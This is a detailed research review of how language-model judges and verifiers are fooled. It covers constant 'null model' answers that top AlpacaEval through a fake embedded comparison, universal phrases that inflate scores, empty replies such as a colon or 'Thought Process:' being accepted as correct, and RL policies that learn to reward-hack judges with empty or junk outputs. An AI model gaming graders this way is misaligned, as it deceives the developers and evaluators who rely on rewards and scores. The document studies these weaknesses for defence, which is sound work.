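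### Earlier attacks on judges: phrases that raise any score

Searches against language-model judges came first, and they began with short phrases rather than whole gibberish replies. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for a phrase that would raise a judge's score when added to the end of any text. The texts were real summaries and conversational replies, so the output still did the task and only the increase in score was undeserved.

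The attacker had full use of one small judge, FlanT5-xl, which has 3 billion parameters. From an English word list, the attacker picked the word that raised the average score most, then the best word to put after it, and so on up to four. This search needed only 40 summaries or 24 conversational replies. On texts outside that sample, a four-word phrase raised the average score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for conversations. With the phrase attached, nearly every text ranked first among its competitors.

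The same method barely worked when FlanT5-xl compared two texts instead of scoring one. The phrases raised the average chance of winning a comparison from the expected 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase can raise a single score just by pushing the judge into a region where it happens to predict high numbers, whereas in a comparison the text with the phrase has to beat the other text. FlanT5-xl's poor scoring of summaries could also explain the difference. Its scores for overall quality had a correlation of 0.25 with human ratings, compared with 0.55 for its comparisons. But for conversations the two correlations were almost equal (0.36 and 0.39) and the difference in vulnerability was still large, so poor scoring can't be the full explanation.

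Raina and colleagues also tried the phrases on three judges that the search had never queried: Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The results were mixed, although their abstract describes maximum scores whatever the text. Phrases meant to raise scores for conversational continuity worked well on all three judges. Those for overall quality worked less well on the stronger judges, and those for summaries gave uneven results. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases than to longer ones, possibly because the later words fitted quirks specific to FlanT5-xl.

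### A constant answer at the top of the leaderboards

The finding about comparisons didn't hold up against an attacker who knew how the judge's input was formatted. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered "null models", which ignore the question and always return the same text, in three public benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's answers, and the main result is a length-adjusted win rate.

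Zheng and colleagues tried to persuade the judge with constant responses that contained self-praise, claims to meet every criterion or instructions to choose the response. The examples they printed won less than 1% of the time. A gibberish string that they optimised against GPT-4 also had little effect on its own.

The successful response was laid out like the judge's own instructions. It contained a fake second comparison between two empty answers, which GPT-4 apparently judged instead of the real one. Because the empty answers were identical, GPT-4 defaulted to its bias toward the first, and the layout made that choice count as a win for the null model. The trick also worked when the benchmark swapped the order of the answers. The null model's adjusted win rate was 76.8%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry from a real model.

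Zheng and colleagues then put a string of gibberish in front of the fake comparison and improved it by random search, keeping the changes that made GPT-4 more likely to choose the null model. They knew the wording of the judge's prompt and could query GPT-4, but they assumed the test questions were secret, so they tuned the string on a few public questions instead.

| Benchmark | Fake comparison alone | With optimised gibberish | Best verified model at the time |
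|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Adjusting for length, a soft bias, increased the reward for this hard exploit. The response with gibberish won 76.9% of comparisons before the adjustment and 86.5% after it, because the formula credits short answers for winning without the help of length.

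Against open judges, nearly all of the attack's success came from the gibberish. The fake comparison alone had an adjusted win rate of 2.9% with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B. Adding gibberish found by a longer random search raised the rates to 95.4% and 95.1%. Zheng and colleagues think the fake comparison tricked GPT-4 more easily because GPT-4 follows instructions better. If so, some exploits get easier as judges become more capable, although the two Llama models are not much evidence for this, since the fake comparison alone did worse against the larger one.

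Most of this work used judges that are now old. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) ran a broader test, with 15 kinds of attack on 10 judge models, and found no model family that was robust to all of them. The standard attacks in that study had only limited success against PAI-Judge, a judging system in real-world use.

There is little sign that AlpacaEval changed in response to the null models. Its documentation, which is undated and may be older than the attack, describes a length adjustment and a random order of answers as safeguards. The constant response benefited from the adjustment and was built to survive the reordering. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a page in a software vendor's glossary, the maintainers last updated the official leaderboard in December 2024, and its data still include a null model in first place. In August 2025 the toolkit gained an option to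 use GPT-4.1 as the judge, but the published rankings still come from GPT-4 Turbo. Klu recommends Arena-Hard-Auto as a better-maintained alternative, though in 2024 the constant response did as well there as the best real model.

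## Why do judges accept a colon or the word "Solution" as a correct answer?

Zheng and colleagues had to design their constant response carefully to fool AlpacaEval's judge. Much simpler responses can fool judges that are given the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues tried ten responses with no content, and some widely used judges accepted most of them on most questions. The best explanation is that when a response contains no answer, the judge supplies one, either by solving the question or by taking one from the reference answer. The experiments so far don't prove this, and some results don't fit it.

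### Ten responses with no content

Four of the ten responses are symbols: a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are reasoning openers: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". Zhao and colleagues submitted each one as the whole response to 18,252 questions from five test sets. Three are mathematical: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (problems from an American competition for strong school students). The other two, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, cover many fields, and their reference answers are often long pieces of text. Every YES from a judge is a false positive, because none of the responses contains an answer.

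The general-purpose judges received the standard prompt, which asks for YES or NO with no explanation, then gives the question, the response under the heading "Solution Process:", and the reference answer. The judges with extra training for marking, which are the last three in the table, received their developers' own prompts. For each of four of the responses, the table gives the percentage of MATH questions on which each judge accepted it.

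| Judge | Blank space | Colon | "Thought process:" | "Solution" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.4 | 91.7 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.0 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.8 | 29.6 | 24.2 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7 | 53.6 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 29.0 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 35.9 |
| o1 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Omni-Judge | 49.4 | 43.4 | 38.6 | 27.0 |
| General-Verifier | 66.8 | 8.3 | 55.2 | 0.6 |
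| Multi-sub RM | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The proprietary models did better than the large open ones, but Claude 4 Sonnet still accepted a blank space more than half the time. The paper's text gives a colon as an example of punctuation that GPT-4o accepts up to 35% of the time, but the matching figure in the results, 35.9% on GSM8K, is for a blank space. The colon's rate on GSM8K was 24.4%.

How often a judge accepts the ten responses depends heavily on the questions. On average across the ten responses, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted them 4.7% of the time on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME, whereas GPT-4o accepted them 21.5% of the time on GSM8K and 3.6% on AIME.

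Multi-sub RM is Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 responses that Qwen2.5-72B had marked. Qwen2.5-72B accepts about 67% of the empty responses on average across the five sets, but Multi-sub RM accepts only 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B before this training. Presumably the marked responses were mostly real attempts, which Qwen2.5-72B marks well, so the training data contained few examples of it accepting empty ones.

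### Does the judge solve the question itself?

Zhao and colleagues base their own hypothesis on the odd way the false positive rate varied with the size of the judge. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the rate was lowest for the smallest model, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The pattern was much the same on all five test sets.

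They suggest that models of different sizes judge answers in different ways. The smallest may just compare the two texts literally and output NO when they differ. Its low false positive rate doesn't show that it judges well, since its verdicts hardly agree with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.10), and a judge that rejected nearly everything would also have few false positives. The models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters may notice loose similarities, such as a shared unit or symbol, but be unable to check the details. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models can compare answers properly.

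On this hypothesis, the largest models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Because the reference answer is correct, a judge that solves the question correctly finds a match and outputs YES, whatever the response contains. Zhao and colleagues sometimes saw Claude 4 do this, against its instructions, but rarely saw it in other models.

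A judge can't solve the question if its prompt contains only the response and the reference answer. Removing the question cut the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted these wrong answers from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, and from 54.0% to 0% on AIME. Qwen2.5-7B's rate started lower and fell from 12.8% to 0.7% on GSM8K.

These large effects also rule out a simpler explanation, that judges mistake the reference answer for the response. An empty response in the standard prompt leaves the reference answer almost directly below the heading "Solution Process:". The prompt without a question has the same layout, but with it the false positives on GSM8K disappeared.

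Removing the question prevents the judge from solving the problem, but it also reduces the task to comparing two short strings, and a colon clearly doesn't match "18". When the question is present, the judge may be more inclined to treat the colon as the start of an attempt to answer it. The result is therefore consistent with the self-solving hypothesis but doesn't rule out this other explanation.

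### What step-by-step judging adds

The standard prompt doesn't let a judge reason in writing before its verdict. Zhao and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning first, and took the majority of five verdicts. Other researchers had found that these techniques make judges more accurate when there is no reference answer, but in this test the results were mixed. The table gives the average percentage of empty responses that each judge accepted, first with an immediate verdict and then with step-by-step reasoning and voting.

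| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model and the subject. But in the second figures, acceptance falls for every judge as the problems get harder. Self-solving predicts this, because a judge can match its own solution to the reference only when it can solve the problem.

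*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the judges, solved 88.2% of problems on GSM8K, 64.6% on a 500-question sample of MATH and 0.3% on the 2024 AIME. As a step-by-step judge, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 87.6% of empty responses on GSM8K, 51.6% on MATH and 4.2% on AIME. The comparison is loose, since the judge was the instruction-tuned version and its AIME set goes back to 1983, but the figures are close enough to suggest a link between solving a problem and accepting an empty response to it.

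Step-by-step judging helped most models on the two general sets. Qwen2.5-72B's average on Multi-subject RLVR dropped from 51.4% to 5.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 9.0% to 34.6%. The experiment changed the prompt, the number of verdicts and the randomness of the sampling at once, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting.

### What self-solving leaves unexplained

When the Llama judges give an immediate verdict, they don't behave as if they had solved the problem. Llama-3-8B accepted 82.0% of empty responses on AIME, and a model of that size is very unlikely to be able to solve most competition problems, especially without writing out any steps. Its acceptance rate barely changed between grade-school and competition maths. A general tendency to output YES when nothing in the response looks wrong would explain these results better.

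A judge that can solve the question doesn't necessarily accept an empty response. OpenAI's o1 reasons before it answers and should be able to solve nearly every GSM8K question, yet it accepted only 17.6% of the empty responses to those questions.

A judge that compared only its own solution with the reference would accept every response at about the same rate. Qwen2.5-72B came close to this on GSM8K, where it accepted each of the ten responses between 77% and 91% of the time. But on AIME it accepted "Solution" 90.9% of the time, a blank space 17.9% and the Japanese word 12.9%. Such a judge would also accept wrong answers as often as empty ones, which Qwen2.5-72B's high accuracy on VerifyBench rules out. If Qwen2.5-72B does solve questions itself, it must do so mainly when the response contains no answer to compare with the reference.

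Judges also produce some false positives when they can't see the question. On NaturalReasoning, removing the question only lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate from 62.3% to 50.1%. This may be partly because the reference answers are long. A judge can often guess the question from a paragraph of explanation, or approve the paragraph because it reads well. Long references wouldn't explain why Qwen2.5-7B still accepted "Solution" on 22.2% of MATH items with the question removed.

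The exact wording also matters. Zhao and colleagues used a model that turns text into vectors to search about 1.5 million short sentences and words for those closest in meaning to three of their English phrases, then tried six of the closest matches on GPT-4o. On GSM8K, it accepted "Let's do this step by step." 50.0% of the time and "Solution:" 36.6%, but "The solution" only 7.6%. The phrases that work well are ones a person might write at the top of a worked answer. Zhao and colleagues similarly think the foreign words succeed because they look harmless and are common in collections of questions and answers. A judge might have learned that a correct solution usually follows such openings, but this can't be the whole explanation, since a blank space or a comma doesn't introduce anything.

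More direct evidence comes from R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a small model that Huang and colleagues trained to check answers and write out its reasoning. In one example, the task was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the response was a single symbol such as "{". The judge's reasoning described the response as a set containing only the number 0.3 and treated that set as equivalent to the number. The judge had filled in the response using the reference answer. In another example, the response was a long string of random characters. The judge copied out the string, stopped reasoning and marked it equivalent to the reference answer without comparing the two.

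These examples come from one small judge, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its verdict. But the first example shows that a judge can fill in a missing answer without solving the problem. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports something similar from a training run, where General-Verifier made up answers for solutions that had none and then approved them.

The evidence suggests a somewhat broader explanation than self-solving. An empty response contains nothing that contradicts the reference answer, and many judges treat the lack of a contradiction as a match. Some may fill in the missing answer by solving the question, and others by copying the reference. Giving a judge a wrong reference answer would help distinguish the two, because a judge that solved the question would reject a colon, while one that copied the reference would still accept it. Zhao et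 al. and Huang et al. used only correct reference answers in their attacks.

### Any one of several hundred strings

Zhao and colleagues chose their ten responses by hand. Li and colleagues automated the search to find out how many other strings have the same effect. Their method, AdvJudge-Zero, needs no starting examples and uses the judge's own predictions of what comes next.

For each of 50 questions, the search gives the judge model the question followed by the words "Solution Process (Final Step Only):" and finds the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. It keeps the 300 most likely single tokens, extends them to get the 200 most likely pairs, and continues up to the five most likely sequences of seven tokens, for a total of 690 candidates per question. It then puts each candidate into the full marking prompt as the entire response and keeps those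 that change the verdict to YES.

To read the verdict, Li and colleagues use the scores, called logits, that the model gives to "No" and "Yes" as the first token of its output:

F = z(No) − z(Yes)

The judge rejects the response when F is above zero and accepts it when F is below zero. At F = 2, NO is about 7.4 times as probable as YES, and a string has to lower F by more than 2 to change the verdict. F depends linearly on the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next token, so every successful string has to shift this state towards YES.

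Li and colleagues measured the shifts in three models. The shifts tended to point away from NO more than chance would predict, but only weakly, with cosines between −0.08 and −0.18, where −1 would be exactly opposite. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't explain why the strings work. They measured only successful strings, and a string had to lower F to succeed.

The search covered six general-purpose judges and four question sets (AIME, MATH, GSM8K and Multi-subject RLVR). In 22 of the 24 pairs, the strings changed more than 90% of the judge's correct NO verdicts. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B on Multi-subject RLVR (79.5%) and Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K (69.3%). For that last pair, the ten hand-picked responses did better than the whole automated collection, at 99.2%.

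In these figures, a question counts as a failure if any string in the collection fools the judge on it, and collections can be very large. The one for Llama-3.3-70B on MATH had 936 strings. If each string worked on only 1% of questions, independently of the others, at least one would work on 99.99% of them. The real strings are individually much stronger, but the questions they work on overlap. The best single string worked on 32.7% of questions, the best ten together on 61.5%, and the best 70 on 71.0%. Only the full 936 reached 99.85%.

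A policy in training gets a reward for the one response it writes, so the rate for a single string is more relevant. Across the judges and sets, the median string changed 30.3% of verdicts, and a tenth of the strings changed more than about 81%. The word "Okay" followed by a comma fooled Qwen3-30B on 87% of GSM8K questions and 65% of AIME questions.

Li and colleagues also tried the ten original responses on these judges, and some of the judges are newer than any Qwen or Llama model in the first tests. Qwen3-30B accepted at least one of the ten on 98.3% of GSM8K questions and 81.8% of AIME questions. The weakness therefore extends beyond the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models in which Zhao and colleagues found it, although the newest judges in either paper date from 2025.

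Li and colleagues also tested LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that gives scores from 1 to 5 instead of verdicts. They inserted strings they had found with a small Llama model into bad answers, and report that the share scoring 4 or more rose from 37.7% to 80.9%. The second figure averages the best string of each length, so it overstates what a typical string does. It also may not measure what they describe. They say they used 100 bad answers, but they give rates such as 74.1%, which can't be a share of 100. Each of these rates equals 20 divided by the number of strings of that length, so they may be shares of strings instead of answers.

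### When a wrong answer stays in place

All the rates so far come from replacement tests, in which the string is the entire response. Li and colleagues also ran an append-only test. They took the reference answer to a different question, put it in a phrase such as "Therefore, ...", and added one of the strings at the end. Without a string, the judges accepted at most 2% of these wrong solutions. With any string from the collection allowed to count, the averages over the four question sets were:

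| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5% |

The drop is steep, even though the any-string rule still inflates these figures and a single string would usually do worse. Qwen2.5-7B fell from above 79% on every set in the replacement test to at most 8% on any set here. We would expect this drop if the exploit depends on the answer being missing. When the response contains a definite wrong answer, the judge can check it against the reference, and most judges detect the mismatch.

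The test may make the judges look a little better than they are, since an answer taken from another question is often wildly wrong. With a string attached, the judges might accept a near miss, such as 398 instead of 408, more often. The samples were also small, with 50 questions per set for every judge except Omni-Judge, which had 300.

The strings that fool Omni-Judge differ from those that fool other judges. When Li and colleagues removed every string containing a special marker, a speaker's role or words such as "answer" and "yes", the success rate on Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. The starting rate was lower because the strings had been found with other model families. Most of the strings that had worked were formatting markers that chat software uses to separate speakers. On Qwen3-30B, the same filter only lowered the rate from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text like "Okay" was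 enough to fool it. The two judges may therefore need different explanations. Chat markers could make a judge misidentify where the response ends and its own output begins, but "Okay" contains nothing that would cause this error.

Such counts can easily mislead. A search on Omni-Judge itself produced 526 strings that turned a verdict to YES, but 491 of them contained the reference answer to one of the test questions, so the judge was right to accept them. The other 35 were real exploits, and each worked on only one question.

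### Thirteen attacks on smaller judges

Huang and colleagues tried a wider range of attacks, 13 kinds in all, on 471 maths problems. For each problem, they chose one response at random from each kind. Only a few kinds are as empty as a colon, such as lone symbols like "{" and strings of 1,000 random characters. Most of the others are messages to the judge that claim the answer is correct, give a fake verdict or imitate a system message. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The fake explanations in it are claims such as that the answer is correct and the writer has checked it.

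| Judge | Lone symbols | Random characters | Fake explanations | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 9.8 | 61.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9 | 5.1 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6 | 20.8 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5 | 10.6 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
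| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 7.7 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Several of the judges that write out text before a verdict, including Qwen2.5-72B, are not highly vulnerable, although Huang and colleagues describe them all that way. Qwen's maths-specialised models did much worse than its general models of the same size. This would fit self-solving, because the maths models are the most inclined to solve a problem put in front of them, but they may simply be worse at following marking instructions.

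xVerify was the most robust. It outputs a verdict directly, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this helps because there is no intermediate reasoning for an attack to steer. That can't be enough by itself, because the general-purpose judges in the first tests were also told to output a bare YES or NO and many accepted a colon most of the time. Their other suggestion is more convincing. Training on nothing but correct-or-incorrect decisions may teach a judge to ignore surface features, and Multi-sub RM, which had the same sort of training, was also hard to fool.

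Accuracy was again a poor guide to robustness. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with extra training in marking answers. Among answers that a rule-based checker hadn't passed, the training raised the share of correct ones that the model recognised from 49% to 62%. It also raised the average success of the attacks from 12.3% to 18.8%, though random characters became less effective. The prompt may explain part of the rise in attack success. In their accuracy tests, Huang and colleagues showed the question to the judges with extra training but not to the others, and an earlier experiment found that seeing the question makes judges easier to fool.

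### Why the papers disagree about the same judges

The same difference in prompts could explain the largest conflict between the papers. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted lone symbols 0.4% of the time, while Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a colon 86.6% of the time on MATH. Huang's team used a prompt for judges without extra training that left out the question and told them to reject nonsense such as random strings. When Zhao's team removed the question from their prompt, the acceptance rate for a colon on MATH fell to 6.8%.

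If large judges are fooled because they solve the question, hiding it should prevent attacks from succeeding more often on the largest models. The results from Huang and colleagues also fit this explanation. Their attacks' average success rate on the general Qwen2.5 models mostly fell with size, from 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.2% at 72 billion, with no large rise among the biggest models. But it isn't certain that the attacks used the prompt that hides the question. Huang and colleagues describe that prompt for their accuracy tests, and say of the attacks only that they paired each fake answer with the original problem and the reference.

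The results for General-Verifier and Omni-Judge are harder to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of AIME questions, and that Omni-Judge accepted a blank space for 49.4% of MATH questions. Li and colleagues tried the same ten responses and counted a success if the judge accepted any of them, so their rates should be at least as high. But they got 0.00% for General-Verifier on AIME and 0.01% for Omni-Judge on MATH.

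The teams' results may differ because they read the verdict differently. Zhao and colleagues used each judge's own prompt. General-Verifier's asks it to reason step by step and finish with a line giving its final decision. Omni-Judge's asks for a short report that extracts the student's answer before giving a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. Li and colleagues take the first token of output as the verdict, and list a limit of five tokens among their evaluation settings. That limit would cut off General-Verifier before it could make up an answer and approve it.

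But this can't be the full explanation. Li and colleagues report that General-Verifier, with its own prompt, accepted correct answers 99% of the time in a separate check, which a judge cut off before its verdict couldn't do. Omni-Judge also accepted their newly found strings on more than 96% of questions in all three maths sets, so their method could register a YES from it. The two papers' results differ slightly even for an ordinary judge. Qwen2.5-7B accepted a colon for 15.7% of Multi-subject RLVR questions in the first paper, but all ten responses together succeeded on only 13.8% in the second.

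Other evidence supports the higher figures for General-Verifier. Huang and colleagues fooled it 5.9% of the time with lone symbols and 28.5% with fake explanations. Li and colleagues, who found a near-zero rate in their main test, also got it to accept false answers to 32 of 100 MATH questions by inserting text that imitated the headings of its prompt. They warn that the near-zero rate doesn't show that the verifier is robust in general.

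## Does training find these exploits on its own?

Ordinary training can find hard exploits on its own. In several published runs, the policy learned to produce empty outputs, single symbols or short openers without ever seeing an attack string. In other runs, policies trained against judges with known weaknesses never exploited those weaknesses. Static tests, which give a judge a fixed set of strings, have been poor predictors of whether a policy would learn to exploit the judge.

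### The run that ended in "Thought Process:"

Zhao and colleagues came across the weakness in a run that used REINFORCE to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a dataset drawn from the web. The policy wrote four responses to each question, or about 120,000 in one pass, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded them against the reference answers.

During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the finished policy about 5,000 new questions from the same collection. It answered 94.3% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and another 3.0% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Thirteen phrases of this kind made up more than 99% of its outputs. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct.

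The run did have a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.01. A policy that always writes the same text has a divergence of ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the starting model would write that text. If the starting model stopped after "Thought Process:" once in a million responses, the divergence would be 13.8 and the penalty about 0.14. The phrase earned about 0.9 on average, so it would still have been well worth writing. (The run also rescaled its rewards, so this is only a rough comparison.)

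This was a single accident, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. But the exploit also worked on questions outside the training set, so the policy hadn't just memorised which questions the judge marked incorrectly.

### How one lucky sample spreads

Most later experiments used a different algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares the responses to one question as a group and gives each an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability:

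advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a hard question. Seven are honest attempts that fail, and the eighth is the word "Solution", which the judge accepts. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. "Solution" therefore gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each honest attempt gets about −0.38. The table gives the advantages for other numbers of accepted responses.

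| Accepted responses out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a success most strongly when successes are rare. This is useful when a policy solves a hard problem for the first time, but training reinforces a first successful exploit just as strongly.

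If the other seven responses are correct and the judge also accepts "Solution", all eight get the same reward and the update does nothing. If the judge rejects "Solution" in that group, its advantage is −2.65. Training therefore makes an exploit more likely on questions that the policy can't answer and less likely on questions where the judge rejects it. Roughly, training will favor a phrase that the policy writes regardless of the question only if the judge accepts it more often than honest attempts succeed. We expect weak policies to be the most prone to exploits, since their honest attempts succeed least often.

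GRPO's handling of length also favors short exploits. The standard objective, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write out in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, averages each response's contribution over its tokens. "Solution" and the end-of-response marker may be only two tokens. At the same advantage, each of them counts 250 times as much as a token in a 500-token solution.

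A limit called clipping slows the change. Once a token's probability has grown by a set fraction in one round of training, further growth no longer improves the objective. Huang and colleagues set this fraction at 28%. If a token's probability started at 0.1% and grew by the full 28% every round, it could reach 50% in about 25 rounds, and many runs last hundreds of rounds.

### Empty outputs in twenty small runs

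Li and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO to test whether it would find exploits without seeing any of the strings from their search. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and the judge was Qwen3-30B. Each run used 500 problems and lasted 500 steps. At every step the policy wrote four responses to each of four problems, for a total of 8,000 outputs per run. They did runs with ten random seeds on MATH and ten on GSM8K.

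They counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong outputs. Five of the ten MATH runs and three of the ten GSM8K runs reached that number. But 200 is only 2.5% of a run's outputs, so a run could meet this threshold while the policy was still doing the task. The policy clearly settled on an exploit in only one of those three GSM8K runs. That run produced 5,629 false positives, and only 7.3% of its approved outputs were correct. The other two produced 275 and 236 false positives, and about 80% of their approved outputs were correct.

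Across all 20 runs, the judge approved 13,190 wrong outputs, 88% of which were empty. That percentage mostly reflects a few very bad runs, because the worst GSM8K run accounts for more than 40% of the total and the spread of the MATH results implies that at least one MATH run also produced thousands. The policies also found some other exploits. On MATH, 33 approved outputs repeated the label "Assistant", and on GSM8K more than 200 were variations on "You are a helpful assistant".

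Li and colleagues traced one MATH run. The policy wrote coherent solutions up to step 149, but its responses then shortened quickly and were empty by step 170. In between, it answered a question about a number with exactly 16 divisors by repeating "AuthProvider" more than 30 times. The judge fabricated a statement that the number is 120, which was the reference answer, and approved the response.

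The same trace suggests that reward from the judge may not fully explain the empty outputs. The run had only 216 false positives, 200 of them empty or nearly so. If the policy kept writing empty outputs until step 500, it wrote about 5,300 of them, and the judge approved fewer than 4% of those. The policy would then have been stuck while receiving little reward, because a group of four zero rewards produces no update. Two of ten MATH runs against a hardened version of the judge also ended in very short outputs, even though that judge approved few wrong answers. Some of the shortening may therefore come from unstable training of a tiny model. Instability can't explain the GSM8K run with 5,629 false positives, where the judge rewarded most of the outputs.

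Li and colleagues replaced the small policy with the larger Qwen2.5-7B and ran three seeds on MATH, which produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives. On average, 85% of the approved outputs were correct, compared with 52.5% for the small policy. This fits the idea that a policy exploits a judge less when it can get more reward by solving problems correctly. But the small policy's median was 168 false positives, so a typical run produced about as many with either model. The difference is that the larger policy had no disastrous runs, and with only three seeds that could be luck.

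The smaller counts are also uncertain because Li and colleagues checked answers with a program that accepted any output containing the reference answer as text or giving an equal number. The program would count a correct answer in an unusual form as a false positive, and would accept a wrong solution that happened to mention the right number. Li and colleagues use the figures only to compare conditions. The main exploit isn't in doubt, because an empty output can't contain the right answer.

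### Two judges that did the opposite of what tests suggested

Li and colleagues also trained against General-Verifier, the small verifier that had resisted nearly all the strings from their search. All five runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 outputs in each were false positives. The policy's solutions often broke off before reaching an answer. General-Verifier then made up an answer in its reasoning and approved the solution.

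These outputs fail the task because they contain no answer, but little exploration was needed to find them, since a small model often runs out of space or stops too early. Training made this failure more common because the judge rewarded it.

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a blank space had fooled General-Verifier. That result might have given some warning, since a judge that fills in an answer for a blank space might well do the same for half a solution. But none of the strings that Li and colleagues had found on other models resembled a solution cut off partway.

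When the 0.5B policy trained against Omni-Judge, however, it did not collapse, because it didn't write the chat-software markers that fool this judge. Omni-Judge rejected what the policy wrote, including empty responses, garbled responses and ordinary wrong answers. A longer run, or a policy more likely to write the markers, could have led to collapse.

### A verifier that held for 450 iterations

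Huang and colleagues trained a much stronger policy for much longer. They started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and used GRPO without a KL penalty, with 1,024 problems per batch and eight responses to each problem. A rule-based program first checked whether the final answer matched the reference, and a language-model judge then checked only the answers that the program had rejected. Exploits can still reach the judge, because the program rejects an answer such as a stray symbol and passes it on.

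To detect exploitation, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and compared its marks with the rewards the policy had received. With the team's own R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B as the judge, marks and rewards stayed close for about 450 iterations on DeepscaleR, a set of maths problems. Then the training reward jumped, GPT-4o's marks fell steeply and the policy's test results collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long strings of meaningless text.

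Both outputs fail the task outright. They took far longer to appear than the empty outputs in the small runs. If each iteration was a full batch, the policy had written about 3.7 million responses before the reward jumped. In a trial run of a few hundred iterations, this verifier would have looked safe.

The same verifier failed on two other sets of questions. On Skywork-OR1, which is also maths, the rewards diverged from GPT-4o's marks at about step 400. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the gap grew to about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the resulting policies. The first two columns of scores are averages over six maths tests, and the last shows scores on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

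| Grader during training | Trained on DeepscaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

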